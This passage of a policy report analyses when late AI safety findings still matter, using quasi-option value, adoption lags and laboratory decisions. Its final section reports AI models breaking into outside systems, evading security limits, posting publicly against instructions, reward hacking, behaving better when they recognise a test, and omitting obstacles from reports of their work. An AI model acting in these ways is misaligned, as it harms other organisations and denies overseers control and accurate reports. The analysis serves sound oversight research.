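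Fisher and Hanemann estimated a quasi-option value for a wild relative of corn that grows in the mountains of Mexico and might help breeders produce a perennial crop. In their partly hypothetical example, developing the land would bring expected future benefits of $3.1 billion, compared with $0.8 billion for preserving it. The quasi-option value was $328 million, so immediate development is justified only if it is worth at least that much more than preservation in the first period.

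Few real estimates of this kind exist. The OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* describes a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value justified more conservation, but mattered much less than valuing the forests' ordinary benefits correctly. It also warns against adding quasi-option value to an analysis that already allows for waiting and learning, because that counts the same benefit twice.

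These results are simplest for all-or-nothing choices, and Hanemann found that some need changing when people can choose how much to develop. A laboratory has this kind of choice if it can offer a model to a few customers first. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the prospect of learning favours caution more widely than economists had thought, though not always.

### Late for one choice, early for the next

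A late result is worth more to the next release when the two decisions are similar. Suppose the laboratory learns for certain, after an irreversible release, that its model was unsafe. Its next model may have the same flaw because the laboratory built it the same way. If the next model does not share the flaw, it has the usual 20% chance of being unsafe.

If the next model is certain to be like the first, the late result is worth 6 to the next release decision. If there is only a 50% chance that it is like the first, the result is worth 2.8. Below about 6% it is worth nothing, because even bad news about the first model would leave the chance of a flaw in the second below the 25% at which the laboratory should hold it. (These figures assume that the laboratory has learned nothing from the first release itself.)

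However similar two decisions are, better information about the second is worth little if the first has removed the options for the second. For example, a laboratory might sign a contract that obliges it to deliver the next model by a certain date, or a government might close the agency that would have enforced a stricter rule.

In *Information and the Dynamics of Environmental Protection*, Fisher and Hanemann (1986) describe an authority that decides in each of three periods whether to control pollution in a lake. If it lets pollution continue through the first two, controlling it in the third will never be worthwhile, whatever the authority has learned by then. Fisher and Hanemann call the second period a critical period, because if the authority does nothing in it, later information has no value for this decision.

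A policy can become irreversible in practice even when the technology allows it to be reversed. Fisher and Hanemann imagine a lakeside steel mill that could later be converted into a bowling alley. The decision to build the mill is effectively irreversible if nobody expects the conversion ever to be worth its cost. Similarly, a laboratory may be able to retrain all its models from scratch but have no realistic prospect of choosing to.

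They also consider damage that becomes irreversible only after a delay, and damage that eventually wears off. In the first case, information stays valuable until the damage becomes permanent. In the second, new information about the original choice is useless until the damage has worn off completely, and then becomes valuable again. For example, a company that signs a three-year contract it cannot cancel has no use for a better product review in the first year, but it will need one when the contract ends. A study due in the third year could be worth more than one due in the first if the earlier one would be out of date by renewal.

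### Why reversing a decision may be harder than it looks

In the recall example, the loss from an unsafe model was 12 no matter when the result arrived. In practice, the loss from reversing a decision usually grows as people come to depend on it. Other companies build products on a model, investors pay for data centres to run it, and governments write rules that assume it will remain available. In medicine, reversing an approval can mean rewriting clinical guidelines, changing doctors' habits and moving patients to another treatment.

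Suppose the loss from an unsafe model that is recalled starts at 0 on the day of release and grows by 6 a year until it reaches the full 30. A perfect result is then worth 4.8 after one year, 3.6 after two, 1.2 after four and nothing after five. The imperfect test becomes worthless after about 4.3 years. A slow study still loses most of its value, even though there is no single deadline for the decision.

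The people who control a decision may also refuse to reverse it, because they have staked their reputations on it or because they profit from it while others bear the harm. If there is only a 50% chance that the laboratory would act on proof that its model was unsafe, the late result is worth 1.8 instead of 3.6, and waiting for the result before deciding is worthwhile if the delay loses no more than 4.2. Laboratories sometimes withdraw models and legislatures sometimes amend laws, but the probability used in this calculation should be how often they do so when the evidence calls for it.

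Some losses cannot be undone. Fisher and Hanemann describe lakes where the trout never return after the pollution stops, because another species has taken their place. Recalling an unsafe model cannot bring back people it has already helped to kill, and if AI systems ever become powerful enough to resist being switched off, a recall may be impossible. In such cases, the expected harm from a mistake depends mostly on the first choice.

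However, waiting can cause irreversible losses too. In the OECD's example of climate policy, governments may spend money they cannot recover if they act early, or allow warming they cannot reverse if they wait. If a laboratory delays a useful medical model, patients whom the model could have saved may die. Quasi-option value is a reason to prefer the more reversible choice, but it isn't always obvious which choice that is.

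People can also become careless when they believe a decision is reversible. Without a recall, the laboratory should release its model only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 25%. If the laboratory is sure that it will later learn whether the model is unsafe, and that a recall would then limit the loss to 12, releasing is better than never releasing as long as that chance is below about 45%. Suppose the chance is 40%. The laboratory releases the model, expecting 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 12 = 1.2. If the recall then proves impossible, the true expected value was 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6.

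Taking more risk because a recall is available is reasonable if the recall will work. *Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) gives some reason to think people handle such choices well. Subjects making choices framed as investments tended to keep their options open when they expected better information later. But people in an experiment know from its rules which choices they can reverse. An executive who wants to launch a product has to judge whether the launch can be reversed, and has an incentive to be optimistic about it.

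### When people can learn only by going ahead

Analyses of quasi-option value usually assume that information arrives whether or not anyone takes the irreversible step, which Fisher and Hanemann call independent learning. For example, scientists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without cutting the forest down. But an oil company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil off the coast of California. When learning depends on acting, there is a stronger case for taking at least some of the action.

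In *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, Charlier considers the extreme case in which only an irreversible commitment produces new information. The usual reason for caution can then disappear, because a person who waits learns nothing. He illustrates this with the release of genetically modified organisms, whose effects in the wild may be impossible to observe in a laboratory.

Some uncertainties about AI can be resolved before a model is released, and others only through use. A laboratory can test beforehand whether a model will explain how to make a weapon, but it can't observe how ten years of daily use will affect children's friendships. Delaying a release is a good way to answer the first question but not the second. People who favour going ahead can therefore be right about some of a model's risks and wrong about others.

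How widely to release a model at first depends on how much use it takes to reveal whether the model is safe. Suppose that releasing it to a tenth of the customers would reveal this for certain, and that an unsafe model would then cause a loss of 1.2 instead of 12. The laboratory could expect 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 1.2 ≈ 7.8, minus the loss from making the other customers wait. A full release with a recall is worth 5.6, so the small release is better if the wait reduces its value by less than about 2.2. A small release would be less useful if the danger appears only when millions of people use the model at once.

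### How to tell whether a deadline is real

Suppose an education ministry plans to buy an AI tutor for its schools in June, and the results of a study on whether the tutor harms children's reading are due in December. Whether the results will come too late to be useful depends on the answers to four questions.

The first is who decides. The ministry may sign the contract, but each school may then choose whether to use the tutor, and parents may be able to refuse it. If so, June is a deadline only for the ministry, and the researchers should make sure their results reach head teachers. But if the minister promised voters the tutor last year, the decision may already have been made.

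A signature, a vote or the publication of a model's weights can close a choice on a particular day. Anyone who uses an AI forecast as a deadline should be able to name the decision that people will no longer be able to make after that date, and should check whether the choice closes for good. The ministry's contract might allow it to withdraw after a year, in which case a study due in December will arrive in time to inform the decision to withdraw.

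The researchers also need to know how great a burden reversal would be in December, who would bear it, and how fast it is growing. The ministry might have to pay a penalty and retrain teachers, and some children might already be reading less well. If the study could reveal only slight harm, this burden may be too great for any result to change the ministry's mind, but if it could reveal severe harm, the result might be well worth having even after the tutor is in every classroom.

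Finally, the study may still be useful if someone faces a similar choice later. The ministry may have to renew the contract in three years, but by then the company may have replaced the tutor with a different system. Other countries might be about to buy the current version. If several of them will decide in the spring, the study may be worth more to them than it ever was to the ministry, provided the researchers identify them before December.

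## How long safety findings take to reach practice

A study of an AI tutor that comes out in December can help a ministry with a spring decision only if an official reads it, believes it and acts on it by then. Researchers first have to do the study and publish it. People inside a laboratory can use their own results before publication, but for everyone else the wait for publication is part of the adoption lag.

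Nobody appears to have measured the whole delay between a finding in AI safety research and its use in practice. Other fields have measured parts of this delay, and a few AI cases have clear dates.

### Doing the study and publishing it

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether chatbots help untrained people make a virus. Between 26 June and 22 August 2025, 153 novices, mostly undergraduates, were given five tasks that stand in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly chose 77 of the novices to use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

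Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three central tasks, compared with 5 of the 76 without it. At growing cells, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% without it, but the difference could be due to chance. Across all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62 times.

The results came out on 18 February 2026, 237 days after the first session. The laboratory work took 57 of those days. The other 180 included analysis, writing and outside experts' review of the risks of publishing.

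By February, the tested models were out of date. Participants started with models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, and had GPT-5 for only about the last two weeks. Anthropic had since released Claude Opus 4.6. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a good estimate of the worst that frontier AI could do. At least one relevant decision also came before the trial began. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards against biological misuse, without waiting for proof that the model was dangerous.

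The trial was also too small. Hong and colleagues chose its size expecting 19% of people to complete the central tasks without AI and 40% with it. Because the true rates were so low, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A larger trial would probably have taken longer, so the models it tested would have been even older by the time it finished.

Some of the trial's findings depend less on which models were tested. For example, high scores on written biology tests were a poor predictor of how much a model helped novices in the lab. A team that repeats the trial with current models should also need less time, because it can reuse the methods and plan with realistic success rates.

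Peer review can take as long as the research. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) uses 180 days as the typical time from submission to publication for papers that test language models, which is close to the median in its sample. Researchers can avoid most of this wait by posting a preprint, a version made public before peer review.

### How old the tested models are

For someone deciding about a current model, the age of the model in a study can matter more than the age of the study. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 medical papers from January 2023 to June 2026. For about half of them, they could measure the time between the release of the newest model named in the paper and the paper's publication. This gap averaged about 4 months in early 2023 and about 18 months in mid-2026. The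 median model age was 21 months in randomised trials and 3 months in preprints.

Some of that rise is automatic, because a model that its developer has stopped updating gets a month older every month that researchers keep testing it. If researchers had kept using the 2023 mix of models, the average would have reached about 33 months. They offset a little over half of this aging by moving to newer models.

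Randomised trials take one to two years from design to publication, but Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute their lag to the choice of model rather than the slowness of research. They found that 62% of trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among papers on families still being updated, trials lagged no more than other papers.

This evidence is weaker than it looks. A team that chose a current model in 2023 and published in 2026 may appear to have chosen a discontinued one, because the developer dropped it during the trial. The measure also seems to be based on each model family's latest release, so a trial of an old version of Claude could look up to date. Half of the trials did not specify which version they tested, and only 22 named a family still in development. Slow research and poor model choices are probably both to blame.

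Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest designing trials so that researchers can replace the model. Hong and colleagues did this when they gave participants GPT-5 on the day OpenAI released it. But replacing the model makes it harder to say which model the result applies to.

Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far tested models lagged in capability, rather than how old they were. They identified 18,574 papers that tested language models in medicine, law, coding and other fields, and scored the best model in 12,668 of them on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. At the time of testing, the median paper's best model was 10.45 points behind the best one available, and this gap was growing by about 4 points a year. For comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 is 11.72 points ahead of Claude Opus 4.

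The size of the gap is uncertain because only 18% of the papers that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full gave the date of the test. For the rest, they assumed testing took place 180 days before publication. The median gap is 3.83 points if they instead assume a full year, and 14.84 if they assume no delay. In the 746 papers with a stated date and a scored model, the median was only 3.52, though these papers may not be typical. Some of the gap also comes from researchers testing a weaker model when the same company already offered a better one.

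Most of these papers are not about safety, but regulators who rely on tests of old models face the same problem. About half of the abstracts state their conclusions about "AI" in general instead of the model tested. A claim that AI cannot do something dangerous could therefore reassure people about newer systems that the study did not cover.

### From publication to use

One way to measure research's influence on governments is to see when policy documents cite it. *Overton* (2022) describes a database of policy documents from around the world, in which the research cited is about 10 years old on average. That figure overstates the time to first use, because governments keep citing studies they first used long ago.

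The Overton data are weak evidence that adoption is getting faster. Policy citations peaked seven years after publication for articles from 2005, four years for articles from 2010, and two years for articles from 2015. But the data stop around 2020, so they could not show a seventh-year peak for articles from 2015. The database has also grown quickly, which could favour recent articles.

*Science cited in policy documents* (Fang, Dudek and colleagues, 2024) found that policy documents had cited only 3.9% of more than 18 million publications from 2010 to 2019. Citations miss some influence, however. UK researchers reported influencing policy in 7% of the funded projects that *Overton* examined, but reported a policy citation in only about 1%. There appears to be no equivalent study for AI safety, so nobody can say what share of its findings governments cite or how long that takes.

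There appears to be no systematic study of how quickly developers adopt safety research. The nearest equivalent covers responsible AI, a field that includes fairness, privacy and explainability. *The Impact of Responsible AI Research on Innovation and Development* (Septiandri, Constantinides and Quercia, 2024) traced 1,747 papers from 2015 to 2022 into patents and public code repositories. Only a small share reached either, taking about a year to reach repositories and up to eight years to reach patents.

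Neither figure shows when a company changed a product. Some of the code may have come from the researchers themselves, and a company can patent an idea and never use it. The patent data also ended in 2022, so the study could not have found a lag much longer than eight years.

### Cases with dates

Individual cases show how quickly developers can adopt an idea when they want it. The next table lists the time between a prominent early paper on each idea and a developer's public use of it or written commitment to it.

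| Idea | Paper | Use or commitment | Delay | Where the researchers worked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human feedback | June 2017 | January 2022, OpenAI's default language models | 4 years 7 months | OpenAI and DeepMind |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | May 2023 | September 2023, Anthropic's safety policy | 4 months | Companies and outside groups |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | May 2023 | July 2025, EU code of practice | 2 years 2 months | Companies and outside groups |
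| Safety cases | March 2024 | February 2025, Google DeepMind's safety policy | 11 months | Mostly outside companies |
| Constitutional classifiers | January 2025 | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | 4 months | Anthropic |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | March 2025 | August 2025, OpenAI's checks on GPT-5 | 5 months | OpenAI |

Learning from human feedback trains a system to produce the kind of output people prefer when they compare pairs of outputs. This method took the longest to reach products, even though OpenAI helped develop it. The 2017 experiments used video games and simulated robots, and OpenAI did not sell access to a language model until 2020. Much of the delay came before the company had a product that could use the method.

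Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether a model could, for example, help someone build a weapon. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found commitments to run such evaluations in all three company policies it compared, but a company can run them without letting the results change a release. The practice also began before the May 2023 paper, since OpenAI let an outside group test GPT-4 for dangerous abilities before releasing it that March.

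A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) cites the March 2024 paper in the table. In October 2024, *Safety cases for frontier AI* urged developers to start producing safety cases. The delay before Google DeepMind's policy was 11 months if measured from the March paper, 4 months if measured from the October paper, and decades if measured from the older practice in industries such as nuclear power.

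*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters, trained on artificial examples generated from written rules, that check users' requests and the model's answers. Anthropic used them with a new model within four months, but researchers kept working to reduce the computation the filters required. A year after the first paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a system that runs its most compute-intensive checks only on exchanges that a lighter check has flagged. It also quotes OpenAI's 2025 description of a tiered system that starts with a fast classifier. OpenAI may have borrowed the idea or developed it independently.

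These cases are weak evidence of the typical delay because they include only adopted ideas. Suppose that companies adopt 10 of 100 safety findings within six months and never adopt the other 90. A table of adopted ideas would show delays of six months or less, even though the typical finding is never adopted.

The cases also can't show that adoption has become faster. An idea published in January 2025 and adopted by late 2026 must have a lag of less than two years. Any slower ideas from the same month are not in the table yet.

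### Findings from inside and outside the company

Researchers inside AI companies don't have to wait for publication, can test unreleased models, and may know when the company will make a decision. *From Principles to Rules* adds that leading developers employ many of the world's top safety researchers and that companies have developed many existing safety practices. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that safety papers from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more total citations than those from leading academic institutions. Citation counts reflect what researchers notice and don't show whether companies use the findings.

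The table gives mixed evidence on whether companies adopt their own research faster than research from outside. Anthropic and OpenAI each adopted their own 2025 research within five months, but learning from human feedback, which was also in-house research, took more than four years. Measuring from publication also makes in-house adoption look faster than it is. Anthropic's engineers, for example, could have started preparing the classifiers for a product long before the paper came out. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a review of published work from three companies, warns that companies may keep some research private for commercial reasons. Outsiders can't measure how long that research takes to be adopted, because it has no publication date.

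A two-year difference would matter a great deal for urgent decisions. If a decision has a median waiting time of two years, the halving rule implies that an outside study used two years later than an inside one would have to be worth twice as much to make up for the delay.

Companies have little reason to commission research that could stop a profitable release, and *From Principles to Rules* notes that market pressure is likely to make them spend too little on safety. Outside researchers may be the only ones who do such research. They can shorten the time their findings take to reach practice by showing results to a company before publication, or by going to work there. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* observes that experts constantly move between universities and corporate laboratories.

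### Medicine's 17 years

Three estimates arrived at the often-quoted figure of 17 years for medical research to reach patients, but they measured different, overlapping parts of the process. *The Answer Is 17 Years, What Is the Question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers that had measured such delays. Few were comparable, because they measured different things between different points in time. The review concluded that what was known about these delays was of limited use to people who manage research. Morris and her colleagues wanted the field to agree on models, definitions and measures first.

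AI safety has the same problem on a smaller scale. The lag for learning from human feedback is 4 years and 7 months if we count from the 2017 paper, or 2 years and 4 months if we count from September 2019, when OpenAI first published results from applying the method to language models. If we count from the 2017 paper to the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the lag is nearly five and a half years.

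An average also doesn't show how much speed depends on urgency. Brunel University's *Time lags in the translation of medical research* lists a 2020 paper by Hanney and colleagues on why Covid-19 research might lead to a vaccine in 17 months instead of 17 years. The first vaccines reached the public even sooner, in December 2020, though they built on decades of earlier research. A serious AI accident might similarly speed up the adoption of safety research, especially research that is ready to use.

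The Office of Health Economics, a British research organisation, notes in *New Study of Time Lags in Translating Medical Research into Practice* that a delay may be desirable if it makes a treatment safer. Similarly, an AI laboratory that hurriedly installs a new filter might block harmless requests or miss an attack that more testing would have revealed.

### When only some people use the result

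Adoption is usually gradual, with some organisations using a result immediately, others years later, and some never. The formula for a stream of *n* decisions a year over *H* years can take this into account. Let *r* be the number of years until the study reports, and *a*(*s*) the share of decisions that use the result *s* years after it comes out. If everyone else continues as before, the study is worth

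$$V(r) = n \times \text{EVSI} \times \int_0^{H-r} a(s)\,ds$$

Suppose a study is meant to inform decisions that continue for ten years, and it reports after three. If everyone used the result at once, it would keep 70% of its value. If use instead rises steadily from zero to 60% over four years and then stays there, the study keeps 30%. Finishing a year earlier would raise that to 36%, but persuading more people, so that use reaches 80% over the same four years, would raise it to 40%. The team would do better to spend time on persuasion than to rush the study.

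Health economists use similar models to compare the value of new research with the value of getting people to act on existing evidence. In the release-or-hold example, the test that catches 90% of unsafe models is worth 4.6 to each laboratory that uses it, and a perfect test would be worth 6. If 40% of laboratories use the existing test, persuading the other 60% to use it would be worth an average of about 2.8 per laboratory (0.6 × 4.6). Making the test perfect without changing who uses it would be worth about 0.6 (0.4 × 1.4). A funder might therefore achieve more by getting laboratories to use an imperfect test than by perfecting it.

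It also matters which results people ignore. A laboratory that already plans to release its model gains nothing from a pass, so all of the test's value comes from the flags. If it releases after every pass but holds after only half of the flags, it follows the test 87% of the time but gets only half of the value. A survey of how often companies follow safety tests could therefore be very misleading unless it separately measured how they respond to flags.

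### Whether AI shortens the wait

AI can greatly speed up some research tasks, but evidence from software suggests that much of the gain disappears before it reaches users. Developers say AI does in minutes work that used to take a day, according to MIT Sloan. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub, comparing those who adopted AI tools with similar developers a year earlier. After adopting the full range of tools, including agents that work without supervision, developers recorded 180% more code changes but worked on only 50% more projects and put out only 30% more releases. In four large app marketplaces, the total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise.

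Demirer and colleagues attribute most of the loss to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and launching a product. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. Suppose that output *Y* depends equally on AI-written code *X* and human review *L*. With that elasticity,

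$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3} + \tfrac{1}{2}L^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

If code and review both start at 1 and review stays the same, doubling the code raises output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

Safety research has similar bottlenecks. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, AI could not have shortened the 57 days of laboratory sessions much, because cells take time to grow and people take time to learn. If AI had halved the 180 days that followed, the results would have come out 38% sooner. If a government then took another year to act on them, the same time saving would have shortened the total wait by only 15%.

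Software may be a poor guide to other fields, and Demirer and colleagues measured how much developers produced, not how long adoption took. AI could shorten the wait much more for studies that mainly involve running tests on a computer. But AI may also help companies release models faster. If it doubles the pace of both safety research and model releases, a finding will still be as many models behind when it comes out.

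### Data that would settle the typical lag

To measure the typical lag, researchers would need to start with a list of findings and follow all of them, including those that nobody adopts. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI* uses a dataset that may be suitable, though it studies a different question. The dataset covers 521 papers and posts on AI safety from 2019 to 2025. For each one, researchers could record when the work began, when it produced a usable result, when it was published, and when a laboratory or government first used it.

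Many of the findings would still be unused, some because they are recent, and leaving those out would make adoption look faster than it is. Medical statisticians handle this by calculating the chance of adoption separately for each year after publication. Suppose that companies adopt 20 of 200 findings in the first year. Only 100 of the findings are at least two years old. Of these, 90 are still unused after the first year, and companies adopt 9 of them in the second. The chance that a finding remains unused after two years is then 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%. Someone who looked only at the 29 adopted findings would see that 20 were adopted in the first year and might wrongly conclude that most findings are adopted that quickly.

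The date on which a finding changed a decision would be the hardest to find. Outsiders can see when a company launches a safeguard or publishes a policy, but it may have made the decision months earlier. Companies could publish the decision date with each new safeguard, along with the research that persuaded them. They could also list the findings they considered and rejected, which would show whether research had arrived too late or had failed to convince them.

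## Which laboratory decisions can still be changed

OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests. In 2026, they published detailed accounts of when they learned that something had gone wrong and what they changed afterwards. These accounts are the best evidence so far on which decisions a developer can still change after bad news arrives.

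A company that builds the most capable models makes five main decisions about them:

| Decision | What closes it | Main cost of reversing it | When a similar decision follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start a training run | Loss of the saved copies from before the problem | Repeated computing and a later launch | Days to months |
| Use a model internally | Actions the model has already taken | Lost work and an investigation | Weeks |
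| Sell access to a hosted model | Contracts, and customers who depend on the model | Refunds and lost customers | Two or three months |
| Publish the weights | The first copy a stranger makes | Nobody can reverse it | The next model |
| Give AI more of the research | Loss of people who can do or check the work | Much slower research | Continuously |

### Starting a training run

Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. If they find a flaw, they can return to an earlier checkpoint and lose only the computing done since then. Anthropic did this in February with Claude Mythos Preview, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The model was in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns whatever behaviour earns a high score. The model had begun writing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that had no reviewer. Anthropic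 took this as a sign of reward hacking, which means scoring well without doing the task. It went back three days, changed the tasks and resumed training.

The longer a flaw goes unnoticed, the more training the company has to repeat to fix it. Anthropic did not detect reward hacking in Claude Sonnet 3.7 until late in training, when going back would have meant repeating much of the run. But it has since been building tools to detect such behaviour in later models.

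By spring 2026, Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them. In April it froze all changes to the tasks for about a month, found problems in over 10% of them, and put those back into use only after fixing them. Even so, some flawed tasks stayed in training longer than they should have because human reviewers dismissed automated warnings as false alarms.

OpenAI changed its training plans after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned run for longer, as it announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It restarted that run on 28 August under stricter security rules, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026).

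OpenAI says that meeting the new rules was very costly and delayed its research, but it gives no total. Axios reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that OpenAI used more than 100,000 chips for the training run behind GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model. Renting 100,000 chips for two weeks would cost about $67 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour. A pause of that length would cost less if the company has other work for the chips, and more if a late launch loses sales. The extra monitoring is a continuing expense equal to roughly 20% of the computing it covers.

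A company can reconsider its training at every checkpoint, so research into why models misbehave can arrive too late for several runs and still be useful. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 tasks in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the model was willing to attack other organisations' systems and tamper with its own scoring. The same model before this training, and several that Anthropic had already released, misbehaved less. This gives any developer a good reason to check its training tasks before the next run, although it does not prove that cheating in training caused the real incidents, and Anthropic does not claim that it was the only cause.

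### Using a model inside the company

Companies usually use new models themselves before selling them. They can cut off a model's access at any time, but they can't undo what it did while it had access. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model built to work alone for very long periods. Once staff were using it, the model got around security limits in ways that earlier tests had not revealed. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added a monitor that can interrupt the model, and then restored limited access. It reported no serious evasion of the new safeguards in the weeks that followed.

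In one case, the model posted a new technique on a public website, although OpenAI had told it to report only on an internal channel. OpenAI quickly closed the post, but other people had already seen it, and six later record-setting entries in a public contest cited it. The technique was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, those people would still have known it even after OpenAI paused the model.

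The Hugging Face incident also happened before release, while OpenAI was testing how well its models could carry out cyberattacks. According to OpenAI, most of the activity came from an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Good's theorem assumes that gathering information is free, but these tests harmed another company.

OpenAI missed and failed to act on several warning signs in the weeks before the Hugging Face breach, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces related activity by its agents back to May and says that the agents caused an outage in early July. These signs came in time for someone to stop the tests. They had no value for that decision because nobody acted on them, and faster research would not have helped.

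OpenAI's disclosure of the incident did inform decisions at Anthropic, which checked its own tests in response and found three cases in which Claude models had entered real computer systems without permission. Anthropic then paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models, briefly paused internal ones, and paused its riskier reinforcement-learning tasks for several weeks. By 31 August it had resumed the evaluations and most of the training, though some high-risk tasks were still waiting for review.

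Pausing evaluations also stops information that a company needs for its next decision. OpenAI tried to limit this problem by moving safety research to its more secure systems first. Anthropic used the pause to improve its evaluations. It admitted in September that its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. It has since added tests for such behaviour, including one that gives a model a task with no legitimate solution to see whether it will break the rules.

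### Releasing access

A developer can restrict or withdraw a model that runs on its own servers. On 7 August, OpenAI decided that Astra might have reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. It delayed parts of the model's development and release while it strengthened the safeguards. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra was at the Critical level, and two days later it released the model, at first limiting the most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. OpenAI also monitors Astra's reasoning and actions after release, and can stop a task that appears to go beyond what the user authorised.

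The Hugging Face incident did not involve Astra, but it changed how OpenAI tested the model. OpenAI used the hardest tasks from the July evaluation to test whether a model would attack forbidden targets when it could not solve its assigned problem. An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried to do so in 56% of tests without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. The comparison may overstate Astra's restraint, because a model that recognises a test may behave better in it than in ordinary use. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes Astra as already highly aware of when it is being evaluated.

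In September, a research model exploited a configuration error to get limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. It resumed training 11 days later, on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents look for ways out of its research environments. The agents found several, including some through previously unknown software flaws, which OpenAI then fixed.

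OpenAI also cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. etnet's *OpenAI因安全隱患取消發布最新AI模型* (2026) reports that Saachi Jain, who is responsible for OpenAI's safety systems, said the model had got worse in two respects. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI was dissatisfied with how well the model stayed within its authorised task and how it told users about the work it had done.

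GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November instead. OpenAI says in the accompanying safety report, which Mowshowitz quotes, that the model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work. That sounds close to one of the two faults that stopped GPT-6.1. The comparison is with GPT-6, so GPT-6.2 may still be an improvement on GPT-6.1, but cancelling that model does not seem to have fixed the problem completely.

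GPT-6.2 Astra was released 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A ten-week study that began on the day of the first release could have been finished five days before the second. At that pace, a three-year study begun the same day would end after 14 further releases. Its findings could still inform the fifteenth if they applied to models that did not exist when the study began.

Withdrawing a hosted model would interrupt customers' work and send some of them to a rival. When OpenAI released GPT-6.2, it was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic was days from selling shares to the public, so a recall would have been particularly expensive for either company. It would also have been incomplete, because customers would have kept the code and documents the model had produced, and a competitor might have copied some of its abilities by training another model on its answers.

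### Publishing the weights

Once other people have copied a model's weights, the developer cannot get the copies back. It can remove the download and publish a safer version, but people can keep using the old one and strip out its safeguards. OpenAI can stop one of Astra's tasks because the model runs on OpenAI's servers, but anyone running a published model on their own computers can switch off the monitoring.

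In the recall example, being able to withdraw an unsafe model added 3.6 to the expected payoff from releasing it. A developer in that position should therefore publish the weights immediately, instead of hosting the model, only if publication adds more than this. The benefits of publication include letting a hospital run the model without sending patients' records to another company and letting independent researchers examine how it works. The developer can get many of these benefits later by hosting the model for a few months and then publishing it if no serious danger has appeared, but it can't publish the weights first and then withdraw them if a danger appears.

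A finding that arrives after a model is published can still be useful. If researchers discover that the model is good at exploiting a common program, the program's authors can fix it. The developer can also use the finding when it decides whether to publish its next model, which may have the same abilities.

A hosted model can become just as hard to recall if someone steals its weights. Anthropic began a company-wide security drive in April partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. A developer that counts on being able to withdraw a model therefore has to protect its weights for as long as the model could be dangerous.

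### Giving AI systems more of the research

A company can hand over its research to AI without formally deciding to. Staff let models write more of the code, run more of the experiments and check more of the results, and each step looks easy to reverse. OpenAI expects that models will soon do most of its security work, including defending against other models. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first model OpenAI has released that meets its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

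The company can no longer change this decision once it has too few people who can do the work or check it. Anthropic's experience with its training tasks shows how that can begin. Its automated tools flagged suspicious tasks, but a human had to judge each one, and by spring problems were arriving faster than people could handle them. A company in that position can hire more reviewers, slow down, or let AI judge the tasks. The last option is the cheapest in the short run, but it leaves fewer people able to notice if the AI judges badly.

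Giving up AI help with research also becomes harder as the models improve. Even if Anthropic's employees greatly overestimate how much its best unreleased model speeds up their work, a company that stopped using such help would fall behind any rival that kept it. A study showing that AI systems make subtle but serious mistakes when they do research would be much easier to act on now than after several more generations of models.

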